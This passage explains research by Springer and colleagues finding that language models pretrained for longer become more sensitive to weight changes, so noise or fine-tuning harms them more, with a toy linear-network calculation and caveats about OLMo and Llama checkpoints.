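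Springer and colleagues attribute this to models becoming more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continues. To test this, they pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise of the same size to each model's weights. The noise raised perplexity on web text more in models that had been pretrained longer. At first, the benefit of extra pretraining outweighed the added sensitivity, but eventually the sensitivity grew faster, and the models with added noise got worse with more pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

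A two-layer linear network, like the one Feng and colleagues used, shows how this can happen, because it learns weak features last. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also gives noise another way to affect the output. With noise of variance γ² in a network of width d, the net change in loss is

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2$$

If 2dγ² is 0.5, for example, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. The weak feature would help an undisturbed network, but it does more harm than good after the noise is added. Real fine-tuning changes the weights in a more orderly way than random noise does, so this explains a possible cause but doesn't show that it applies to large models.

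A lower learning rate during fine-tuning can offset the greater sensitivity of models pretrained for longer. Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave each model its best performance on the new task. Even then, longer pretraining led to worse perplexity on web text for some tasks, and for a few it also harmed performance on the new task. Lowering the rate further could delay the damage, but the model then learned less.

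The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was still falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as number of training tokens, which weakens the comparison. The experiments on small models avoided this problem by lowering the learning rate to zero in every run, and the effect remained.

Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in OLMo-7B, even after 3 trillion tokens. OLMo-7B was trained on about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so it may not have reached the point where the effect begins. Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. It is uncertain whether this ratio determines when the damage starts, though limited capacity, which Marek and colleagues studied, would also make heavily trained small models more vulnerable.
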